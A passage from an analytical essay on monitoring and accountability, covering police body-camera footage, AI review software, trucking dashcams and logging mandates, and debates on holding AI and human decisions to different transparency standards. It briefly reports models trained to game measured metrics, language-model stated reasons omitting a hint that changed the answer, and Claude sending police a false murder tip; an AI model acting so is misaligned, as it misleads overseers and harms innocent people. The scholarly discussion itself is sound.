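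ICE's policy gives the agency even more explicit control over its footage. After its officers kill or seriously injure someone, a committee that includes senior officials and lawyers reviews the video. ICE releases it promptly only if that is "in the best interests of the agency", according to *ICE will release body camera video only when seen in the agency’s ‘best interests’* (Foley, 2026). The director can block or delay release indefinitely. ICE's acting director, David Venturella, replied that the limits protect investigations and people's privacy, and are similar to those at other federal agencies. Those are fair reasons to hold back some footage, but they don't justify making the agency's own interests the test. Foley notes that in Chicago, a separate watchdog has direct access to police video and routinely publishes footage of shootings within 60 days.

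### Reviewing hours of video

Police departments record far more footage than anyone can watch. Phoenix officers uploaded more than 483,000 hours in 2020, which would take about 280 people a year of full-time work to view. Studies suggest that supervisors, prosecutors, journalists and everyone else together view 5 percent or less of what cameras record (Watts, del Pozo and colleagues, 2025, *Does automated feedback impact the acceptability of AI-generated police body worn camera*). An officer who learns this has less reason to worry about the camera.

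Several companies now sell software that checks all of it. Watts and colleagues studied one such program, Truleo, in two Arizona police departments in 2024. It transcribes the sound from each recording, ignoring the picture, and searches the text for phrases that suggest insults, threats or force. It then puts each encounter into one of three groups:

- **Highly professional:** the officer spoke at least 25 words before taking official action, was not impolite, and neither threatened nor used force.
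- **Substandard:** the officer was impolite, and a supervisor confirmed that this broke the department's rules.
- **Standard:** everything else.

These definitions leave out much of what cameras were supposed to catch. An officer who explains himself courteously for 25 words and then searches someone without legal grounds could earn the top rating, and one who uses excessive force without swearing would rate as standard. The software may well encourage better manners, and the supervisor's check protects officers from false alarms, but the ratings mostly measure how officers talk.

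Watts and colleagues surveyed 84 officers on whether they accepted the software, but did not test its effect on their conduct. Officers viewed it more favourably in the department where it emailed them praise for highly professional encounters. Acceptance matters because police can refuse these tools. Unions in Seattle and in Vallejo, California, opposed them, and the police in Aurora, Colorado, let their contract with Truleo lapse even though researchers had linked its software to more professional behaviour.

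Software that analyses the video itself could catch more, but current models often misread it. Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage* (2026) reports that in one out of four cases, they couldn't identify basic details such as whether an officer handcuffed someone or drew a gun. A department could still use such a model to choose which recordings a person should watch, but it would be a mistake to assume that the recordings it didn't flag contain no problems.

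Outsiders can use the same tools if they can get the footage. Human Rights Watch's *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) explains how the organisation used AI to analyse body camera video of Brazil's deadliest police raid.

### When someone watches and nothing follows

Reviewing more footage doesn't help if the reviewers approve everything. A federal monitor in New York sampled stops whose footage police supervisors had already reviewed. The supervisors had judged every stop proper, but the monitor, who came from outside the department, watched the same videos and found 37 percent of the stops unconstitutional.

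Even an honest internal review may not lead to discipline for the misconduct it finds. In September 2017, New York officers shot and killed Miguel Richards, who was standing still in his bedroom with a small knife, apparently in a mental health crisis. It was the city's first police killing recorded on body camera. The department's investigators called the shooting justified but also found that Richards had posed no immediate danger and that two officers had broken the rules by acting without a supervisor's permission. They recommended disciplinary charges. The police commissioner overruled them and instead took three vacation days from each officer for stopping to get pizza on the way to the call.

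In 2017, body cameras in Minneapolis recorded Derek Chauvin kneeling on a 14-year-old boy for 15 minutes. Supervisors had access to the video and cleared him. Three years later, he murdered George Floyd by kneeling on him in a similar way.

New Orleans did more with its recordings. Under federal oversight, its police department hired four auditors to review footage and check that supervisors were reporting problems. The city's civilian watchdog also had direct access to the footage. Use of force and complaints fell, and the department credited the cameras and the extra scrutiny. But there was no comparison group, and the federal oversight brought other reforms at the same time, so nobody can separate out the auditors' effect.

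### Cases that footage decided

The best evidence for cameras comes from individual disputes. In Cincinnati in 2015, an officer who had killed a driver at a traffic stop said his life had been in danger. His camera footage showed otherwise, and prosecutors charged him with murder but dropped the case after two juries failed to agree. In August 2023, Philadelphia's police said a man had lunged at officers with a weapon before one of them shot him. Footage showed him sitting in his car, and the district attorney charged the officer with murder. In Memphis, video contradicted the first police accounts of Nichols's death, and five officers faced state and federal charges.

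In each of these cases, a prosecutor or public pressure took control away from the department. Chicago's watchdog, which doesn't have to ask the police for video, has used footage to get officers fired.

Footage also helps investigators resolve ordinary complaints. New York's review board found that investigators could decide a case on its merits, instead of closing it as inconclusive, roughly twice as often when they had footage. This is the third benefit Judge Scheindlin hoped for, and it has better support than her hope that cameras would change how officers behave. A clear recording can help either side, since it can exonerate an officer or show misconduct.

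The trials compared officers with cameras to officers without, usually in departments that kept control of the footage and watched little of it. They therefore tested recording alone, whose average effect on police use of force is small and may be zero. The effect of combining recording with independent access to the footage and real penalties remains largely untested, and Lum and colleagues found no research on whether cameras make the police more accountable. In May 2020, New York's police oversight board asked the police 212 times for footage it needed as evidence and got 33 responses.

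## Dashcams and electronic trucking logs

A dashcam is a small camera behind the windscreen that films the road and sometimes the driver. Police chiefs put body cameras on their officers, but many motorists have bought dashcams to protect themselves. Many Russian drivers began using them around 2010 because swindlers were staging crashes, by reversing into the car behind or throwing themselves onto a bonnet, and many drivers didn't trust the traffic police or expect a court to take their word. When a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in February 2013, so many dashcams recorded it that people around the world could watch it from dozens of angles.

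Dashcam footage can quickly settle simple questions of fault, such as who had the green light or whether the car in front reversed. It is less useful for anything outside the frame, and a forward-facing camera may not show a motorcycle coming up alongside or its own driver looking at a phone. The driver usually has the recording, so nobody has to spend years asking a manufacturer for it, as the victims in the Tesla case did. But a driver who was at fault can keep quiet about the video.

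### When having no footage becomes costly

That freedom to keep quiet affects drivers who have no camera. Suppose an insurer handles 100 disputed crashes and the truck driver was at fault in 40 of them. With no cameras, the insurer should put the chance that any one trucker was at fault at 40 percent. Now suppose half of the 60 blameless truckers send in footage that clears them. Of the 70 truckers who send nothing, 40 were at fault, or 57 percent. If 54 of the blameless truckers send footage, 40 of the remaining 46 were at fault, or 87 percent. An innocent driver without a camera therefore looks more likely to be at fault as other drivers buy cameras, even though cameras are voluntary.

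American trucking companies, known as carriers, also have more direct reasons to buy cameras. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), their regulator, keeps safety scores that can affect a carrier's insurance premiums and its business with cautious customers. According to Carrier Atlas' *ATRI Launches Driver-Facing Camera Study, Seeks Fleet Participants*, since 2024 a carrier has been able to get a crash removed from its score with video proving that another driver caused it. Some insurers give discounts of 5 to 10 percent for dashcams. Others refuse to renew a policy after a single at-fault crash unless the carrier installs them.

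A basic system costs $30 to $50 per truck each month, or $360 to $600 a year. On a truck that costs $10,000 a year to insure, the discount would save $500 to $1,000, which could cover the whole cost of the system. The carrier may lose drivers, however, because some refuse to work with a camera pointed at their face. Carrier Atlas calls the safety benefit "still anecdotal", but this overlooks some published research.

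### Four silent weeks, then a light and a coach

The US government paid for an early test, which Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute describe in FMCSA's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010). Two carriers each had recorders in 50 trucks. Carrier A drove long distances in the south-east, and Carrier B made local deliveries in the north-west.

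Each recorder had one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. When the truck braked, swerved or jolted hard enough, the recorder saved the previous eight seconds of video and the next four, then sent the clip to the manufacturer, DriveCam. An analyst there discarded false alarms such as potholes and scored the rest for severity.

For the first four weeks, the system collected clips, but managers couldn't see them unless there was a crash. For the next 13 weeks, a light on the recorder flashed whenever it saved a clip. Managers could watch the clips and were supposed to go through the more serious ones with the driver. Recorded safety events per mile fell by 38.1 percent at Carrier A and 52.2 percent at Carrier B.

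The cameras were running in both periods, and the drivers knew it, so the start of recording can't explain the drop. The body camera trials mostly tested that effect. The second period differed in that drivers got an immediate signal and their bosses began looking at the recordings.

The percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. The usual test of statistical significance allows for a change in either direction, and Hickman and Hanowski planned their sample around it. But the p-values they report, 0.046 and 0.03, match a test that counts only falls. The usual test would give about 0.10 and 0.07, both above the normal threshold of 0.05. In a shorter version of the study, *Evaluation of an Onboard Safety Monitoring Device in Commercial Vehicle Operations*, Hickman, Hanowski and Ajayi describe the overall effects as small, because drivers varied so much.

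The trial also had no group of drivers who stayed in the silent phase throughout, so a change in weather, routes or workload could have caused part of the fall. Managers chose which trucks to include. Only 36 drivers at Carrier A and 41 at Carrier B remained in the analysis, after others quit, withdrew, had faulty recorders or provided too little data. Comparing each remaining driver with his or her own earlier record reduces the bias from these losses, but the results still exclude anyone who left because of the camera.

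The light and the coaching were introduced together, so the main results can't separate their effects. Hickman and Hanowski tried to separate them at Carrier A by comparing 13 drivers who had watched a video with their manager and 23 who had not. Events fell by 42.4 percent among the coached drivers and 34.1 percent among the others. Only the first fall was statistically significant by their test, and they took this as a sign that coaching with video strengthened the effect. But the absolute falls were practically the same, at 0.70 events per 10,000 miles for the coached drivers (from 1.65 to 0.95) and 0.72 for the others (from 2.11 to 1.39).

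Coaching may have done more to reduce severe events, which fell by 75.5 percent among the coached drivers and rose slightly among the others. Neither change was significant, and Carrier A had only 16 severe events in the 17 weeks. The two carriers together had three crashes in the silent weeks and four in the much longer second phase, too few to show any effect.

### What drivers changed

Dividing the study's counts of particular behaviours by the miles driven gives a more detailed picture.

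| Recorded per 10,000 miles | Carrier A, silent | Carrier A, coached phase | Carrier B, silent | Carrier B, coached phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safety events | 1.9 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Driver not wearing a seat belt | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Following too closely | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Drivers seem to have started wearing seat belts without keeping a greater distance from the vehicle in front, though the rise in close following at Carrier B starts from only five cases. A seat belt can protect the trucker but not the people in the car ahead. The pattern at Carrier B fits what its managers did. Only one of 14 drivers who answered a questionnaire about a coaching session had watched the video as part of it, and the usual feedback was a message to all drivers, such as a reminder to wear seat belts.

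Some of Carrier B's improvement may not be real. Drivers there distrusted the programme, and the number of clips in which they had blocked the driver-facing camera rose from two in the silent weeks to 276 in the coached phase. Analysts can't tell from a blocked view whether the driver is belted, on the phone or asleep. At the original rate, Carrier B would have had about 246 safety events in the coached phase, but the analysts counted 117. If the blocked cameras hid the other 129, there was no improvement. Hickman and Hanowski acknowledge that the sabotage casts some doubt on this carrier's results.

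Chicago's police had a similar problem with sound, which the city tolerated for years even though it had bought equipment that could record what officers said. After an officer shot and killed 17-year-old Laquan McDonald in October 2014, dashcam video contradicted police accounts that he had been advancing on officers, but it had no usable audio. A 2015 police department review found that about 80 percent of its dashcam videos had no sound, and blamed officers' errors and, in some cases, deliberate damage. The news site DNAinfo Chicago reported that officers had hidden microphones in glove compartments and removed batteries.

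DriveCam's manufacturer, by then called Lytx, later paid Hickman to estimate the programme's potential national effect. He applied the earlier results to federal crash data and concluded that it could save 801 lives a year if every large truck and bus had it. He assumed that deaths would fall in line with hard braking and failure to wear a seat belt, which the original trial was far too small to test. He also assumed that every carrier would coach its drivers properly.

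*Study Says Video-Based Safety System Could Cut Fatalities 20%* (Lockridge, 2014) reports that Lytx opposed a law requiring its own product. Del Lisk, a vice president at the company, said a mandate couldn't guarantee driver coaching, and that without it a carrier would have only "a crash recorder, not a driver improvement tool". This objection deserves some weight because a seller has little reason to turn down millions of compulsory customers, although a company might also fear that a mandate would bring in cheaper rivals.

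In a later Virginia Tech trial, drivers received coaching for nine months before the system was removed. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that the rate of severe events fell by 73 percent at one fleet and 69 percent at another during the following two months. If that result holds elsewhere, some drivers form habits that outlast the monitoring.

### The electronic logging mandate

The United States has tried compulsory recording of truckers on a much larger scale. Federal law has limited their hours since the 1930s because tired drivers crash. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) describes a limit of 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour working day, followed by a required ten hours off. For decades drivers recorded their own hours in paper logbooks, which made cheating easy. Many had a reason to cheat, since carriers typically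 pay by the mile, and some said their dispatchers set schedules that nobody could meet legally.

An electronic logging device connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. FMCSA first tried to require these devices in 2010, but a federal appeals court struck down the rule the next year, partly because the agency hadn't addressed the risk that carriers would use them to harass drivers. Congress ordered a new rule in 2012. *Electronic Logging Devices and Hours of Service Supporting Documents* (Federal Register, 2015) set out that rule, which took effect on 18 December 2017. The mandate is national, and under it drivers can no longer write their own record of how long they drove.

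The Department of Transportation forecast that its electronic logging rule would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year. Some evidence supported the forecast. In FMCSA's *Evaluating the Potential Safety Benefits of Electronic Hours-of-Service Recorders* (2014), another Virginia Tech team compared trucks with and without electronic recorders at 11 carriers, over 15.6 billion miles. Trucks with recorders had 53 percent fewer violations of the driving-hours rules and 11.7 percent fewer crashes.

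But these were mostly large carriers that had chosen to install the devices. The difference in crashes that the trucker could have prevented was only 5.1 percent. If the recorders had made truckers drive better, those crashes should have fallen by a larger percentage than total crashes, which include those that were someone else's fault. The larger overall difference suggests that the two groups of trucks also differed in some other way, such as where they drove. The mandate was supposed to prevent fatigue-related crashes, but the study had too few of them to detect an effect.

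### Fewer long days, more speeding

Scott, Balthrop and Miller tested the mandate itself in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (2021). According to a summary by Walton College, the business school where Balthrop worked, they used data on four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable truck crashes from January 2017 to September 2018.

The researchers needed a control group because 2018 might also have had more freight, worse weather or stricter policing. They used eight large carriers that had installed the devices years earlier. The mandate changed little for these carriers, so any change in their figures should reflect other causes. Subtracting that change from the change at small carriers gives an estimate of the mandate's effect, a method economists call difference-in-differences.

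*Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the three researchers' MHL News article about an earlier version of the study, gives figures that illustrate the method. Police and inspectors recorded 248 unsafe-driving violations a week by independent owner-operators in 2017 and 356 a week over roughly the same months of 2018, a rise of about 43 percent. Violations by large carriers rose by 6.5 percent. Assuming the owner-operators would otherwise have followed the same trend, their figure would have reached about 264, and the actual figure was about 35 percent higher.

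The 2021 paper estimates that carriers with a single truck had 43 percent fewer hours violations but 26 percent more unsafe-driving violations, which include speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes. Crashes at small carriers did not fall compared with those at large ones, and may have risen. In the earlier analysis, owner-operators' weekly crashes rose 11.6 percent, and the University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports a 9 percent rise for carriers with two to 20 trucks.

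Scott, Balthrop and Miller explain the results with an idea from criminology called offence displacement, in which monitored misconduct falls while unmonitored misconduct rises. The electronic logging device made extra hours hard to hide, but drivers' pay still depended on the miles they covered. A trucker who used to cover 700 miles by driving illegally for 12 hours averaged about 58 miles per hour. To cover the same distance in the legal 11 hours, the driver has to average about 64.

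The same thing could happen at the benefits office if it logged how long caseworkers spent on each claim and penalised the slow ones. Caseworkers might refuse claims with missing documents instead of telephoning the claimants, and the log would show a faster office. Replacing them with software wouldn't necessarily avoid this, because developers train models to score well on whatever they measure. Google's small training run on written reasoning had a similar result.

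### Doubts about the trucking results

Steve Bryan, who ran the trucking data firm Vigillo, told the trade magazine CCJ that he had found the opposite trend. Inspectors began enforcing the mandate strictly on 1 April 2018, and he found a "very dramatic" fall in speeding violations across the industry between the eight months before that date and the eight months after it. He credited the tracking systems that carriers often buy with their logging devices. These systems can report a truck's speed to the office. He did not dispute the findings on crashes.

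His explanation is plausible for carriers with a safety department that reads the reports. An owner-operator has no boss watching the speed data, so the same device could slow down one driver and hurry another. But fleet size can't explain the whole disagreement, because unsafe driving violations rose in every size category, according to the University of Arkansas release. Bryan's comparison also has no control group, its "before" period includes more than three months when the mandate was already in force, and it compares a period containing the whole winter with one that is mostly spring, summer and autumn.

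The case for displacement also has a weak point, because violations appear in the data only when an officer records them. An officer who once would have cited a small carrier's driver for a false logbook might now find a clean log and cite the speeding instead. The control group of large carriers doesn't rule this out, because their logs were already in order. But a change in what officers cite could not explain why crashes did not fall.

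That failure is less conclusive than it sounds. Land Line's *ELD mandate hasn’t reduced crashes, study reveals* gives the researchers' figure of 1,717 truck crashes a week before the mandate, or about 89,000 a year. If the government counted crashes the same way, its forecast of 1,844 prevented crashes amounted to a fall of only 2 percent. The effect should have been larger among the small carriers that had to change, but a busy year for freight could easily hide a benefit of that size. The researchers adjusted for freight volumes and the number of registered carriers, but small carriers may still have had more reason than large ones to take extra work in 2018.

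Later figures don't resolve the question. CDLLife's *ELD mandate only increased trucker deaths & fatal crashes, multiple studies show* cites federal data in which large-truck crashes rose by 11 percent from 2017 to 2019. Those totals have no control group and don't adjust for how far trucks drove, so they can't show that the mandate caused the increase, as the headline claims. The pandemic then disrupted traffic in 2020. The forecast benefit hasn't shown up in the national totals, but the evidence that the mandate made roads more dangerous is much weaker than the evidence that it made drivers keep to their hours.

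Hours violations fell after the electronic logging mandate but did not stop. Before the mandate, inspectors found an intentional hours violation in 10.6 percent of inspections of owner-operators. This fell to 8 percent in the first months and 6 percent under strict enforcement, then levelled off. Scott, Balthrop and Miller think inspections are so rare that some drivers still find it worth breaking the rule. Across all carriers, the share of inspections with an hours violation dropped from 6 to 2.5 percent, according to Supply Chain Dive.

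The researchers proposed more flexible hours rules, so that a small carrier's driver who loses half a day at a warehouse isn't forced to rush. The research arm of the owner-operators' association, which had fought the devices, welcomed the finding that they hadn't improved safety. But it warned that safety advocates might use the rise in speeding to argue for devices that limit a truck's speed. When monitoring one behaviour shifts the risk to another, one response is to monitor or control that behaviour too, and perhaps others after it.

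### Hours are not the same as tiredness

The law limits truckers' hours because there is no convenient test for fatigue like the breath test for alcohol. The Congressional Research Service notes that crash investigators are reluctant to list fatigue as a factor because they may have to defend the finding in court. Estimates that up to 20 percent of truck and bus crashes involve a tired driver are therefore uncertain.

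In June 2014, a truck hit the limousine bus carrying the comedian Tracy Morgan, killing one passenger and seriously injuring four other people. Before starting work, the truck's driver had driven his own car for 12 hours from Georgia to Delaware. A device connected to the truck's engine would not have recorded those 12 hours, even if it recorded every minute he spent driving the truck. Such a device also can't detect whether a driver sleeps while parked for ten hours.

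### How the logs changed the job

Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell, interviewed truckers, company staff and inspectors for her book *Data Driven*. *'Data Driven' Review* (Levinson, 2023) summarises her case against the electronic logging mandate. Many truckers see themselves as skilled professionals who know when they are too tired to drive, and Levy writes that electronic tracking is "completely antithetical" to that view of themselves. She argues that the rule treated the least powerful people in the industry as liars, when many were trying to reconcile schedules and pay that other people had set.

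The rule requires only a record of working time that inspectors can retrieve. But once the device is in the cab, a carrier can add software that tracks the truck minute by minute and warns the driver about braking too hard. Levy describes dispatchers using a truck's data and a weather forecast to overrule a driver who thinks the road ahead is too dangerous. The driver knows more about the conditions, but the dispatcher now has enough information to argue. This is close to the harassment that worried the appeals court in 2011.

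Levy also found that electronic logs made some inspections worse. With paper logs, a trucker handed the book out of the window, and the officer could take time to check it against fuel and food receipts and question the driver about discrepancies. With electronic logs, the officer often had to climb into the cab and work through the device with the driver nearby. Levy says that officers who had been trying to catch drivers breaking the rules found themselves reluctantly cooperating with them, and carried out fewer and less effective inspections as a result. The mandate raised the share of violations that were recorded but may have lowered the share that anyone found.

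Some of this could improve with better equipment and training, and a log that an inspector can download in seconds should eventually be quicker to check than a handwritten one. Drivers' pay is harder to fix. Truckers often wait hours at a warehouse to be loaded or unloaded, usually without pay, and the wait counts toward their legal working day. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that this costs drivers $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion a year, or about $1,300 to $1,500 each, and says it encourages them to speed afterwards.

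Levy thinks the devices could have a place in a healthier industry if they came with economic reforms. They could even help drivers show how long a warehouse kept them waiting, because they record when a truck stops and starts. But the mandate gave drivers no right to be paid for that wait, although it let inspectors punish them for exceeding the legal hours.

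## Whether people and machines are held to different standards

Body cameras and trucking logs recorded people who kept their jobs. Premise 4 compares such people with software, on the assumption that reviewers judge both by the same standard.

Reviewers could depart from that standard by being too strict with either the AI system or the caseworker. Suppose the man whose claim the office refused in March appeals to a tribunal. If an AI system made the decision, the tribunal might insist on knowing how it weighed his savings against everything else in the file, even though one sentence of reasons from a caseworker would have been enough. That would hold the AI system to an unfairly strict standard. An auditor comparing the two might instead mark the caseworker down because nobody can see which documents she read or in what order. But the office never asked her to record that, so the missing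 record isn't evidence that she decided badly.

Unlike the caseworker, the Wall Street employees who texted about business from their own phones broke their firms' rule about messages. A missing record counts against someone who had a duty to keep it and the means to do so. The caseworker had neither, so any complaint about her thin file should be made against the office.

### The argument that regulators ask too much of AI

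The philosophical debate is mostly about explanations. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) argues that regulators hold AI to a standard that people could not meet. It criticizes, among other things, a 2018 report in which a House of Lords committee said nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks.

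Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can't show how they actually reach their decisions.
2. We accept the reasons they give anyway, because those reasons are enough to justify a decision.
3. AI tools can supply reasons of the same kind.
4. The standard should depend on how much is at stake, whoever or whatever decides.
5. So reasons of that kind should be enough from AI too.

Zerilli and colleagues support the first premise largely with research about judges. One review found that publicity about a case sways judges about as much as it sways jurors. Judges may also settle on the outcome they think fair and then search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's opinion of whether a witness was believable. Even a judge who lists the factors behind a sentence, and the weight she gave each one, can't say how her brain arrived at those weights.

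The second premise draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of explaining behaviour: by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires. He called the last the intentional stance. If Mary stays in on Saturday night, a friend will be satisfied to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A full description of her neurons would be much longer and help the friend less.

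The examples offered for the third premise come from car insurance. A pricing tool can show how much a driver's age, experience and night-time trips counted for or against her. It can also show that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 percent of her driving had been at night.

There is good evidence that people misreport their own reasons, including the earlier experiments with stockings and photographs. But that evidence can also support a stricter standard for both people and machines. If a caseworker's stated reason is often not the real one, perhaps a tribunal should stop treating a stated reason as enough, whoever offers it. Pointing out that caseworkers are opaque doesn't answer a claimant who objects to an opaque AI system, because the claimant may have good grounds to object to both.

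Zerilli and colleagues support a legal right to an explanation, and they accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified once it became much more accurate and less biased than people. They also write that, as far as they know, nobody has argued that algorithms have more potential for transparency than people do. Felten had argued something very close to that in 2014, and the case for preferring AI because it is easier to audit depends on that claim. If a tribunal can examine software more deeply than a person at little cost, holding it only to a caseworker's standard would leave useful evidence unexamined.

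### When the design matters

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments for holding algorithms to a higher standard. The first starts from the 2018 Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people after a false reading from a faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the nose of a Boeing 737 Max down. In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. That description is accurate, but it would not help an engineer prevent the next crash, because the engineer needs to know that the design relied on a single sensor.

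Design can also help explain what people do. Some people with a neurological disorder shout obscenities involuntarily, a symptom called coprolalia, and it would be a mistake to explain this as a wish to insult anyone. According to Günther and Kasirzadeh, the difference is that engineers can usually describe how an algorithm is built, while nobody can yet trace most human decisions to the wiring of a brain. Engineers can also change an algorithm much more easily, which makes them more responsible for what it does.

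This is a good argument for examining software closely, but it may not require a double standard. After an air crash, investigators look into the pilots' training, sleep and medical history as well as the software. In both cases they seek whatever explanation they can get with reasonable effort, and this rule happens to yield more from software. The rule also suggests that the benefits office's engineers would need a design explanation if the system kept misreading bank statements, but that one would be out of place in an ordinary refusal letter.

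Their second argument concerns systems that nobody can describe in terms of beliefs at all. They imagine a neural network that looks at 1,200 pixels and correctly identifies pictures of dogs. One of the quantities it relies on might be

*x*₁⁷ × (1 ÷ *x*₂³) × *x*₄ × ∛*x*₅,

where each *x* is the colour of a pixel. No belief such as "dogs have four legs" corresponds to this. An analyst might discover that turning one pixel blue changes the answer for one picture, but the same change may do nothing to the next. A second program could offer a readable approximation, but nobody could check whether it matched what the network was doing. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only a design explanation is available for such a network, so a double standard is unavoidable until better methods arrive.

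They are right that the insurance examples don't carry over, because a pricing tool that uses five named facts about a driver is much easier to explain than a network of this kind. But an explanation of the design would be little use to the man in March, because he couldn't learn from the formula whether his nationality counted against him. A replay test could show this without anyone having to interpret the network. The office could also choose not to use such a system for claims.

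Language models complicate both sides of this debate. They write out the kind of reasons that Zerilli and colleagues wanted, but in Anthropic's experiments, those reasons often failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer.

### Mistakes that people wouldn't make

Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts for the sake of argument that AI is as transparent as people, but denies that this makes it a mistake to demand more transparency from AI, because the two are opaque in different ways. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments and work in broadly similar ways, whereas AI systems change fast and are trained on different data for different goals. He concludes that the hidden processes in people are more stable, more uniform and safer than those in AI.

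Hill's extreme example comes from writers who fear that AI could destroy humanity. An AI system told to make paper clips might follow its instructions in some strange way that turns the whole universe into paper clips. No human manager would do that, however poorly she understood her own motives. His more everyday example is discrimination. Human racism tends to take familiar forms, so people know roughly where to look for it. He worries that AI will invent new forms and new ways to hide them.

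The incidents of 2026 give this some support. A clerk practising on made-up tasks would be very unlikely to send the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, as Claude did. But unfamiliar mistakes call for more testing, and demanding better explanations may do little to uncover them. Hill's criteria could also favour a machine in some settings. An office that saved a copy of one model and used it unchanged for five years would have a more stable decision-maker than a team of caseworkers with high turnover. Hill says that being human is not what matters, so the extra scrutiny should ease as a system builds up a long, predictable record.

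Other replies don't depend on whether people or machines are more opaque. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) argues that people who ask "why?" want only some degree of justification, which is much less than full transparency. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe a duty of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using an opaque system sometimes violates it. A caseworker who approved 50 refusals an hour without opening the files would presumably violate it too.

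### Why people seem easier to understand

Some of the difference in treatment may arise because we overestimate how well we understand other people. In 2022 Andrea Bonezzi, Massimiliano Ostinelli and Johann Melzner argued that people and algorithms are both black boxes. They proposed that we think we understand people's decisions better because we imagine how we would decide and assume that others do the same. We do this less with software because it seems less like us.

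Later experiments tested the idea on intravenous drips, which either pharmacists or robots can mix in hospitals. Gong, Tang and Peng (2024), in *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI pharmacy intravenous admixture services*, first asked 200 patients at a Chinese hospital whether they would prefer a pharmacist or a robot to mix a drip. They told the patients that both performed about equally well, that neither cost extra, and that patients would not meet whoever mixed the drip. Even so, 187 chose the pharmacist.

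In another experiment, 130 people imagined needing a drip and rated how well they understood the way a pharmacist or a robot would prepare it. They then described the process in as much detail as they could and rated their understanding again. This method exposes overconfidence because people often discover while writing that they know less than they thought.

| Rated understanding, from 1 to 7 | Before explaining | After explaining |
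|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Robot | 3.30 | 3.27 |

People overestimated how well they understood the pharmacist but not the robot. A separate group of 130 people took a three-question quiz about the process. Those asked about pharmacists averaged 1.14 correct answers, and those asked about robots averaged 0.95. Each question had three options, so random guessing would average one correct answer.

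Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found the same kind of illusion about medical decisions in five experiments with 2,699 people. The illusion helped explain why people were reluctant to use medical AI.

About half of the gap in the ratings remained after people had tried to explain the process, so the drip experiments don't show that the whole difference is an illusion. The quiz covered details such as how many times someone checks the prescription and whether the syringe tilts. A patient might fail it and still know useful things about pharmacists, such as that they don't want to harm patients and that they make more mistakes when tired. Mixing a drip is also a mechanical job, unlike deciding whether somebody qualifies for a benefit.

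Feelings of understanding are easy to change. In a further experiment with 200 people, Gong and colleagues showed some of them a consent form before they rated the robot. Those who saw it rated their understanding at 5.19 on average, against 3.72 for those who didn't, and also reported more trust. Gong and colleagues recommend such forms to hospitals, but this experiment had no quiz, so it can't show whether the readers learnt anything.

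This is a problem for a newer argument about opacity. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even an accurate system lacks legitimacy if it is opaque, because the people it governs can't see its reasons in terms they understand. If feeling that they understood were enough, the benefits office could gain legitimacy with a well-written leaflet. An explanation that lets claimants spot a wrong decision, such as "we counted €15,000 that you received on 3 March as savings", would protect them better. The owner of the wrecked van could answer that at once, whether a caseworker or a machine had written it.

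### Starting from how bad people are

Arguments for AI often begin by listing human failings such as bias, slowness, inconsistency and forgetfulness, and one can now add poor record-keeping. Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this the "Awful Human Argument" and say it compares "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones".

Part of their objection is that machines change the decision itself. A system that works from data gives more weight to what can be measured, such as test scores in college admissions, and less to an applicant's unusual experience. Another part concerns decisions with no correct answer. There is a correct answer to whether a defendant committed a crime, but the right sentence depends on what punishment is for. A program that predicts reoffending can't determine how much reoffending should matter. Its prediction may also be impossible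 to check, because the sentence affects what the defendant does later.

They also do not think adding a person solves the problem. People tend to defer to a machine's output and miss its errors. In one experiment, researchers gave participants the warnings that Wisconsin's highest court requires to accompany a program that predicts reoffending, and the warnings had no significant effect on the participants' decisions.

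Part of Solove and Matsumi's argument is out of date. Language models can read a claimant's letter about his illness, so software no longer has to reduce everything to numbers. The argument also covers only decisions about people. Solove and Matsumi mostly set aside driverless cars, where an injury does the same harm whether a person or a machine was driving. At the benefits office, the argument applies more to a request for leniency than to whether someone's income is over the limit.

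Their main point holds even for routine claims, though, and it applies to records as well as decisions. The AI system's log isn't good evidence just because the caseworker's note is poor evidence. If the log has no field for who approved the refusal, a tribunal couldn't use it to find out who was responsible. Both records have to be good enough to answer the questions that claimants and tribunals will ask.

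### Reasons that could justify different treatment

A difference in treatment is unfair only if nothing justifies it. Four possible justifications come up repeatedly, and they support quite different policies.

**Workers' privacy** is a reason to record people less than machines. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in passing that people have a right to protection from intrusive kinds of transparency and machines do not. An office that filmed a caseworker's face all day would learn when she was upset or unwell, and the truckers in Levy's study resented this kind of monitoring. Storing every step a model takes harms no worker. Privacy limits how the office watches the caseworker, but it gives her no right to keep her reasons secret from a man she has refused. Instead of filming her, the office could require a short statement of the facts and the rule she relied on.

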